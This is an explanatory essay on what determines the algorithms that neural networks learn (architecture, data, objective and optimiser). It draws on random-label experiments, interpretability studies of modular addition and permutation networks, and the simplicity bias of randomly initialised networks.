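# Where the algorithms learned by deep networks come from: architecture, data, objective and optimisation

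## What a learned algorithm is, and what could determine it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A programmer designs the network's structure, in which an input passes through layers of simple arithmetic, but training sets the weights. It changes them little by little until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The trained network turns each new input into an output through a series of internal steps, and this series is its learned algorithm. The algorithm's form could come from the network's structure, the examples, the goal of training or the procedure that adjusts the weights, and most likely comes from several of these together.

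### How training works

In a typical layer, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training also needs a score for how wrong the outputs are. This score is the loss. For a language model, it measures how poorly the network predicts the next word. With a given set of examples, the loss depends only on the weights, so a computer can work out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the slopes and moves again:

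θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is all the weights after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A weight of 2.00 with a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 1.95. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. SGD estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

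*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a training run into four ingredients. The architecture is the fixed pattern of operations whose weights are set by training. The data are the training examples. The objective, which the paper calls the task, is the quantity that training tries to reduce. The learning rule consists of the update formula, its settings and the initialisation, which is the set of random values the weights start with. Researchers can inspect all of this, since they can record every weight and gradient. The difficulty, according to Simon and colleagues, is that the four ingredients interact, and the resulting dynamics are nonlinear and involve a huge number of variables.

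### Weights, function and algorithm

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so that its output is six times the input. Weights of 1 and 6 give the same output, as do infinitely many other pairs. The weights are therefore distinct from the function they compute, and many settings of the weights can produce the same function. Some functions can be produced by far more settings than others, which a later section covers.

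*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) defines an algorithm as a set of steps that solves a problem by manipulating data in a particular format. It distinguishes the algorithm from its implementation in neurons and connections, a distinction that goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr.

For example, the parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string has an even number of ones and 1 if it has an odd number. Three bits allow eight inputs, of which four (001, 010, 100 and 111) have parity 1. One way to compute parity is to store all eight answers in a table and look up the right row. Another is to go through the bits from left to right, keeping track of whether the number of ones so far is even or odd.

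In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote the running version as a program and compiled it into the weights of a transformer. In this architecture, which is behind most current language models, each position can use the contents of other positions. Every position starts with its own bit. In each layer, a position whose left neighbour has finished combines that neighbour's parity with its own bit. On the input 1, 0, 1, the stored values become 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two, and the last value, 0, is the answer.

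The table and the running count compute the same function on three bits, but the table doubles in size with every added bit. At 20 bits it has 1,048,576 rows, while the running count needs 19 updates. If a row is missing, the table gives no output for that input, whereas the running count can still compute one for an input it hasn't been given before.

Networks that compute the same function can differ greatly inside. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this exactly for two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input x by one matrix of weights and the result by another, y = W₂W₁x. Inserting any invertible matrix Q and its inverse between the two, as in (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x, leaves the output unchanged, although every hidden value may change. For a task about placing items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solve it perfectly while the hidden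 values of the items, drawn as points, form the outline of an elephant. Most of this freedom disappeared when they required the smallest possible weights, because that fixes how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer and allows only rotations and reflections of the hidden values.

A rotation hardly counts as a new algorithm, though, and there is no sharp line between a new algorithm and a new layout of an old one. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of trained networks, don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanism. A workable rule is to call two algorithms different when their intermediate results differ. For example, one network might compute a running parity on the way to its answer while another does not.

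### The random-label experiment

An old guess is that a trained network does well on new inputs because its architecture can express only a limited range of functions, so that only sensible rules fit the training examples. Classical learning theory made this guess precise with a measure called capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a set of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small enough relative to the number of examples, low error on the examples guarantees, with high probability, low error on new data from the same source.

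Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained ordinary image networks with the same settings as before. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its accuracy on test images was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing would give. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels. Random labels slowed training by a factor of only 1.5 to 3.5, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay on the experiment.

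The capacity was the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, so it can't explain why only one network generalised. The old guess also fails if we count only effective capacity, the part of what the architecture can express that SGD reaches. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if the effective capacity were small, the network would have made many errors on the random training labels, and it made none.

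Explicit restraints don't make the guess correct either. Zhang and colleagues got the 85.75% without them, and adding a penalty on large weights and randomly cropping the training images raised it only to 89.05%.

### No free lunch

The data alone can't explain which algorithm is learned, even though only the labels changed. Parity of three bits shows why. Suppose the training examples cover six of the eight rows and leave out 110 and 111. There are four ways to label the two missing rows. A learner that continues the parity pattern answers 0 and 1. It is fully right under one of the four labellings, half right under two and fully wrong under the last, so its average error is one half. Any other pair of answers has the same average error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through the same table with bowls of oatmeal, tasty or not,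 in place of bits.

This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Every learning algorithm has the same expected error on unseen inputs, averaged equally over all possible labellings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also presents a version without the averaging. In this version, for every learner there is some task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly.

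Four candidate functions fit the six rows. The learner's answers on the last two rows must therefore come from a preference among those four. This preference is its inductive bias, and an explanation based on data alone omits it.

Bias alone is not enough either. A preference for parity improves accuracy when the missing labels follow parity and reduces it by the same amount when they are the reverse. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible target function. One list describes the learner and the other describes how probable each target is in the world. Performance is the sum of the products of matching entries, so neither list determines it alone.

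The usual objection to averaging uniformly over all labellings is that nobody meets uniformly random labellings in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue that this averaging amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert uses the uniform average to prove results about other distributions, and doesn't defend it as a description of the world. So the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out that one bias suits most of the problems people care about.

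Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks favour functions with short descriptions. In one test, they reshaped tables of figures, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones even though neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated. Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of the word "simple" in such arguments, because a change of encoding can turn a short description into a long one, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function with its accuracy on new data. This criticism does not invalidate the measurements, but an explanation of generalisation based on a preference for simple functions needs a stated measure of simplicity and evidence that real data are simple by the same measure.

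### Two questions and their evidence

If the training set includes all eight rows, there are no new inputs to generalise to, but the network may still contain either a lookup table or a running count. People often confuse the question of why a network does well on new inputs, which is about its function, with the question of which steps it carries out, which is about its algorithm.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites while software mutated the small networks that drew them. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the whole function. The researchers rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without altering its computation, then gave the same architecture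 fresh random weights and trained it with SGD to draw the same skull.

The two pictures look identical, so no test of the output could have revealed that the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and later layers build on it, and changing a single weight can alter the mouth or close an eye. The symmetry appears only at the output of the SGD network, where changing a weight warps the picture incoherently.

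The evidence for generalisation is accuracy on examples held back from training. To identify an algorithm, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations and intervene on them. They look for a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation, and check that it reproduces the full network's answers. They can also swap intermediate values between two runs. Suppose a network seems to hold a running parity after two bits. That value should be 1 on the input 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the input 0, 0, 0, while the final answer is 0 for both. If researchers copy the value from the second run into the first, a network that really uses a running parity must combine 0 with the last bit, 1, and answer 1. This is a demanding test because neither original run gave that answer.

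The swap test is not conclusive, however. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on parity of two bits and searched it exhaustively. Two incompatible algorithms both passed the swap test perfectly, and many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a further weakness in larger networks, where using different but equivalent examples of the same concept can yield a substantially different circuit. A wrong hypothesis has few chances to fail on a task with four possible inputs, so the ambiguity may well shrink on richer tasks. Even so, a claim that a network runs a certain algorithm is most useful when it is accompanied by the rival algorithms and the interventions that distinguished between them.

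### Attributing a result to one ingredient

We can test whether an ingredient matters by changing it and holding the others fixed. The random-label experiment does this and measures accuracy, but the same method can show whether the learned algorithm changes. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a task called twisted XOR, in which four points are labelled by the parity of their first two coordinates, and a third coordinate also separates the two labels by an adjustable gap. When the gap is large, a small network uses two neurons to read the label from the third coordinate. When the gap is small, it devotes one neuron to each point, which is in effect a lookup table. Only the data changed, so the data caused the switch, but the experiment doesn't show how. The original study explained the switch as a competition between two solutions that training learns at different speeds. Whittington and Dorrell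 get the same switch from a penalty on neural activity and connections.

Architecture can have a similar effect. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) studies networks that count how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. In these networks, the same kind of layer acts as a lookup table in some architectures and detects counting-related features in others.

It is hard to change only one factor at a time. The skull networks differ in more than the use of SGD, because Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and their networks grew new parts over generations. Kumar and colleagues warn against blaming SGD as such. Width is also hard to change in isolation. In standard setups the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a learning rate left unchanged becomes less suitable.

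The ingredients also interact. Zhang and colleagues tried a second architecture, a plain network with about as many weights as Inception but without its image-specific structure. Both architectures fitted both sets of training labels perfectly.

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | True training labels | Random training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 10.48% |

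The choice of architecture makes a difference of 33 percentage points with true labels but less than one with random labels, so its effect here can't be specified without also specifying the data.

The table's apparent ranking of the ingredients also depends on which alternatives are compared. Randomising all the labels lowers Inception's test accuracy by 76 points, and changing the architecture lowers it by 33, but fully random labels are about as drastic an alternative as anyone could pick. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a share of the labels, test error rose steadily with that share. A light enough corruption must therefore lower accuracy by less than the change of architecture does, which reverses the ranking.

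Parity illustrates the same point for algorithms. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every input length. Flipping any one of n bits changes the parity, but for a function that a one-layer transformer computes, the number of bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs, grows only about as fast as the square root of n. Two layers are enough with some unusual design choices, and four are enough without them. In a comparison that includes a one-layer transformer, architecture therefore determines whether a general method for parity is available. Among transformers that can all express such a method, architecture may still make it easier or harder to learn, but the outcome also depends on the examples, the objective and the learning rule.

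## Modular addition: one task, several architectures, and a dispute over the algorithm

Modular addition is the task on which researchers have read learned algorithms most fully from the weights, yet they disagree about whether a change of architecture changes the algorithm. The task is ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, as the hours do on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. A network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and gives every possible answer c a score. Its answer is the c with the highest score. With p = 59, the value in most of the experiments below, there are only 3,481 inputs, so researchers can run all of them and look at every neuron. (These networks often fit their training pairs long before they get the held-back pairs right. A later section deals with this delay, known as grokking.)

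### Addition by rotation

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does the task. The network had learned to place each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Adding a and b then amounts to adding their angles, and the sum wraps automatically because a full turn leads back to the same point.

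Call the angles of a, b and c α, β and γ. The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and its sine, and gets the coordinates of the summed angle by multiplying:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

It then scores each c by how well γ matches the summed angle:

cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ = cos(α + β − γ) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

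The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. The network computes this score at a few frequencies and adds up the results. For example, with p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and frequencies 1 and 2, the right answer is 1.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
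| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone would also have given c = 1 the highest score, but only by 1.00 to 0.62. With p = 59 that margin shrinks to 0.006, because the nearest numbers on the circle are only a 59th of a turn away. Changing k only changes which numbers are the neighbours, but combining two frequencies widens the margin because their neighbours differ. In the table, 0 and 2 score close to the right answer at frequency 1 but below zero at frequency 2, and 4 and 5 do the reverse.

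How many frequencies are enough? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for frequencies chosen at random. With m of them, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and even odds, p = 59 needs four frequencies, and a modulus a hundred times larger needs only eight. Trained transformers are in this range, typically with three to five main frequencies.

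### Clock and pizza

The rotation method needs multiplication, and an ordinary layer doesn't multiply its inputs by one another. Its only nonlinear step here is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Attention can multiply, because it computes weights from the input and applies them to other parts of the input. To see what happens without that ability, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a one-layer transformer with ordinary, trainable attention to one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network multiplied coordinates as above, which they called the clock, and that the second used another method, the pizza.

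The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

The second factor is a direction, at half the summed angle. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. The next layer doubles the angle, which gives the summed angle itself. The first factor is still there, however, so the two methods produce different scores:

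clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With p = 7, both 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 equal 1. The clock gives the right answer a total of 2.00 in both cases. The pizza gives it 2.00 for 4 + 4 but only 0.85 for 3 + 5, because 3 and 5 lie apart on the circles and their midpoints are closer to the centre. The best wrong answer for 3 + 5 gets 0.34. The worst case is a pair on opposite sides of a circle, because the midpoint is then the centre whatever the sum. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies also helps the pizza here, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

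ReLU can approximately double an angle, although this also seems to require multiplication. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that each neuron responds most to midpoints in one direction, φ, and raises the scores of answers in the direction 2φ. The summed outputs of many such neurons, with their directions spread around the circle, approximate an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The integral is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the estimate was off by 3 to 5%.

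The main evidence for two methods came from the pizza's extra factor, which makes the right answer's score depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured how much that score varies among pairs with the same difference, as a fraction of its overall variation. The fraction was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with trainable attention. After they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula explained 75%.

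They also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of trainable attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. They attributed this to widening strengthening a network's ordinary layers more than its attention.

The score formula doesn't reliably show which method a network uses, though, because a network can compute midpoints internally and still produce scores that look like a clock's. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete scores of a constant-attention network, without isolating circles. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation, against 86% for the pizza formula. Most neurons carry a weaker second signal at twice their main frequency, which helps in exactly the cases where the midpoint is near the centre. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the companion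 circles but judged that they played little part in the final answers.

### One disc and a torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, re-examined the same architectures and concluded that both implement the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the values entering the first ReLU layer. Within each group, each of the 3,481 input pairs is a point with one coordinate per neuron, and together the points form a shape.

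Their theorem starts from what they call a simple neuron, whose value before the ReLU is

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ′)

where the phases φ and φ′ are fixed offsets for the first and second input. If the two phases are equal, the expression becomes

(cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ

Every neuron in the group is then a mixture of the same two quantities, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the points form a disc. If the phases aren't tied together, the neurons carry four separate quantities, cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. According to the theorem, one of these two shapes occurs with probability 1 if all the neurons are simple and both phases follow the same distribution, spread over a continuous range. Under these assumptions, a clock can't occur, since it would produce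 a circle with coordinates cos(α + β) and sin(α + β).

They first tested this on a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the discs were nearly identical. The torus appeared in a third kind of network, which has no attention and receives the embeddings (learned coordinates) of a and b side by side. In that network, four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

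In a larger test, they trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. When a neuron's phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b. The pairs clustered along the diagonal for both attention types but not for the networks with side-by-side inputs. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two attention types were about 0.03 apart, while the side-by-side networks were 0.17 to 0.20 from them. The researchers also computed the number of holes in each shape, using 100 networks of each type at each of three depths. The first layer gave mostly discs for both attention types and a torus for side-by-side inputs, and later layers moved towards a circle, which is the shape of the answer.

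The architecture explains the torus. A layer that receives the sum of the two embeddings has to treat a and b alike, so its phases for them are equal. If the layer instead receives the embeddings concatenated, it has separate weights for a and b, and the phases can differ.

The theorem is weaker evidence against the clock than it seems, because it assumes simple neurons, which add a function of a to a function of b, and so already excludes products of the two. The case against the clock therefore rests on the measurements, which are less clear for trainable attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in those networks also contain a term that depends on a + b, which is what a clock would compute. They describe the attention as a weak nonlinearity. They also recomputed a measure from the earlier study that compares how sensitive the scores are to each of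 the two embeddings. The two attention types were 0.78 apart on this measure, compared with 1.35 for the most different architectures, though some individual networks overlapped. Part of the 0.78 may come from learning rates and weight penalties, which also differed between the two types. The most likely reading is that trainable attention usually produces the pizza algorithm with some clock computation mixed in.

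Even this covers only networks with circular embeddings. In the 2023 study, 34% of the fully accurate one-layer transformers passed the strict test for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. In some of the others, the embeddings of the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work.

### A common abstract algorithm

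McCracken and colleagues make the broader claim that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm resembling the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under that theorem, a number's remainders can identify it. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a given remainder are evenly spaced and form a set called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

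A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbours on a frequency's circle. In the p = 7 table, for example, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at frequency 1 and 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2, so only 1 is in both sets.

The evidence covers transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, networks of fully connected layers without attention) with one to four layers. Over a wide range of training settings, replacing the neurons' values with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, consistent with the bound. With modulus 66, which is not prime, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

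This is good evidence for a shared template, but the template is loose. It requires several frequencies, and neurons that respond to neighbourhoods of the answer, but it doesn't specify how the network combines a with b, which is how clock and pizza differ. The same study also found finer differences between architectures. In MLPs, separate waves in a and b were enough to describe the neurons in every layer. In transformers, describing the neurons after the first layer often required waves in a + b as well. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used every available frequency, 29 of them for p = 59, whereas adding an embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

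### The dispute over permutations

A similar argument arose over a harder task, in which the network combines two reorderings of five items into one. There are 120 such permutations, which form the group S₅. Order matters, since swapping the first two items and then rearranging the last four can give a different result from doing it the other way round. A network that used the same embeddings for both inputs and added them would fail, because the sum would be the same in either order.

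*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, proposed a generalisation of the clock. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(x) to each permutation x so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹), which is largest when z = xy. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the clock's score.

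Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional representation that tracks whether a permutation is even or odd. In their account, a neuron checks one fact about the result, such as whether item 1 ends up in place 5. The first permutation moves item 1 to some place, and the second moves some place to place 5. Item 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when those two places are the same. The neuron assigns the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation and the opposite values for the other, so the two values sum to zero exactly when the places match. The permutations that agree on such a fact form a coset, and 25 of these checks identify any permutation.

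Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on permutations of five or six items, and more than 99% of the neurons had values that followed cosets. ReLU turns negative sums into zeros, which makes them look like matches. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which removes this confusion, the average loss on S₅ fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ without any retraining, a drop that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

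Both sides were partly right. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation and is also constant on cosets. They proved that a neuron's input weights can have both properties only if the weights come from a set of vectors that the representation permutes. For one representation of S₅, this set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

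This also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another. The more common one has a smallest set of five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that uses a network's weights to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy, in less time than running the network on every input. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the one based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. That failure is only weak evidence against the coset explanation, because it could reflect choices made in writing the program. About half the networks still lack a full explanation. Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that couldn't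 be using the coset method as described. The results went in the same direction, so those interventions are weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they first seemed.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) links the two descriptions numerically. The experiment removed every representation of S₅ except those that reveal at most whether a permutation is even or odd. This leaves 60 equally plausible answers for each pair, so counting cosets predicts an accuracy of about 1 in 60. The exact number of correct answers depends on which pairs are held back, and the trained networks matched the predicted number every time, including 146 out of 8,640 on one split.

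### MLPs and transformers move in opposite directions

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that architecture affects how networks represent inputs on both tasks. The team trained MLPs and transformers on modular addition with p = 113 and on S₅. They grouped the inputs by correct answer and tracked the cloud of points that each group forms just before the final layer. In both architectures the clouds shrank and lost dimensions during training. In MLPs, however, the centres of the clouds became more aligned with one another, while the directions in which the clouds spread became less aligned. The opposite happened in transformers.

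Chou and colleagues take this as a sign of qualitatively different mechanisms. They may be right, but these measurements summarise only one layer, and two networks could differ in them while carrying out the same steps. The paper is also inconsistent about whether less aligned spreads make the clouds easier to separate, so only the directions of change are safe to use. "MLP" is also a broad category, since summed and side-by-side inputs already produce different shapes in the first layer.

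### What the symmetry fixes

In modular addition, a correct sum a + b = c stays correct if we add 1 to both a and c, or to both b and c. If a network's scores have this symmetry, they depend only on a + b − c and can be written as a sum of waves in a + b − c. Even a lookup table that gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0 is such a sum, with all the frequencies in equal amounts. The cosine formula in the output is therefore weak evidence for any particular algorithm.

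Single-frequency neurons are better evidence, because a lookup table can work without them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) trained a two-layer network on all 225 pairs from a 15-element group, which left no new inputs to generalise to. Each neuron still settled on a single frequency. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found circular structure. A standard theory of classifiers predicts instead that the final layer spreads the p answers over p − 1 dimensions.

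The symmetry doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses. For a prime p, multiplying all the numbers by a constant can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so the task favours none of them. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts and found that the main frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the possible values. For groups in general, *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only after training.

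Whether architecture changes the algorithm depends on how much has to match before two algorithms count as the same.

| What has to match | Constant and trainable attention | Summed and side-by-side inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Waves at several frequencies, added into one score | Same | Same |
| Shape of the first-layer values | Nearly the same (disc) | Different (disc and torus) |
| Form of individual neurons | Some differ by a term in a + b | Different phases |

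*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) draws the line at the first row, counting networks as having the same algorithm if they share the wave-based computation, even when one spreads it over 254 neurons and another over 154. The previous section's rule, that algorithms differ when their intermediate results differ, draws it at the second row. By that rule, switching from summed to side-by-side inputs changes the algorithm more clearly than switching from constant to trainable attention, the change that started the dispute. A torus keeps a and b separate, whereas a disc records which two numbers came in but not their order, which addition doesn't need.

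## Which functions untrained networks favour

An untrained network already computes a function, determined by its random starting weights. If most random weights give functions of a similar kind, training begins with a preference for such functions that comes from neither the data nor the optimiser. Researchers measure this preference by drawing random weights many times and recording which functions the networks compute.

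### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Some functions have a much larger share of the settings than others. For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. It always outputs 0 on the input 0, 0, which leaves eight conceivable functions. If both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron computes OR in a quarter of the draws, when both weights are positive, and always outputs 0 in another quarter, when both are negative. It copies its first input in an eighth of the draws. It never computes AND, because neither weight could be positive on its own, yet their sum would have to be.

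These shares form the prior over functions. The prior probability of a function f is the total probability of all the weights that compute it:

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution of the starting weights θ, and the bracket equals 1 if those weights compute f and 0 if they don't.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated this prior for functions of seven binary inputs. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and could express almost all of them. Ten billion uniform draws from these functions would almost certainly contain no repeats, but the random networks produced some functions many times.

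When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which follows Zipf's law. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of 1.1%, about 10³⁶ times its probability under a uniform draw. The formula also implies that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, since only about ten of those orders can be observed directly with ten billion draws. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the relationship between rank and probability.

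This preference is separate from the theorems showing that neural networks can approximate any reasonable function. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that histograms can also approximate any such function.

### The simplicity bound

The common functions were simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a result in algorithmic information theory, which limits how probable an output of a random process can be:

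P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of complexity reduce the upper bound by a factor of about 1,000.

Ideally, K would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the function's table of outputs. No general procedure can compute that length. Researchers instead write the 128 outputs as a string, in a fixed order, and apply a Lempel-Ziv method, which reads through the string and collects the distinct patterns it is built from. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give the formula for a string of n bits:

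K = log₂(n) × (patterns reading forwards + patterns reading backwards) / 2

With n = 128, each pattern adds 7, so a function with ten patterns in both directions has a complexity of 70. A constant function has a complexity of 7 by definition.

The bound applies only to a map that is itself simple and sends many inputs to the same output. It gives the form a bias would take but, as Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, doesn't prove that any particular map is biased. The evidence that networks have this bias therefore comes from the sampling experiment, in which every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The bound is also only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function may still be very improbable.

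A program of a few lines can compute parity, but parity is long when written as a logical OR of ANDs. Mingard's 2025 thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies a simplified network with discrete weights whose architectures correspond exactly to such expressions. The network's prior exponentially favours functions whose shortest such expression is short. For seven-bit parity, that expression needs 64 clauses, one for each input with an odd number of ones, and no seven-bit function needs more. The thesis treats parity as a special case with poor generalisation.

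A function can also be simple in the sense that it gives most inputs the same output. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) measured how evenly a function's outputs split between 0 and 1, and proved that adding ReLU layers to infinitely wide networks strengthens the preference for functions that give nearly every input the same output. Parity is far from simple by this measure too, because it outputs 0 for 64 inputs and 1 for the other 64. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists further notions of simplicity, such as low frequency and few linear pieces, and stresses that they aren't equivalent. So the experiments establish a strong preference for functions that are simple by several related measures. They give much less support to the stronger claim that networks prefer short programs, for which *Understanding Generalization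 Requires Universal Induction* reports only "some indications".

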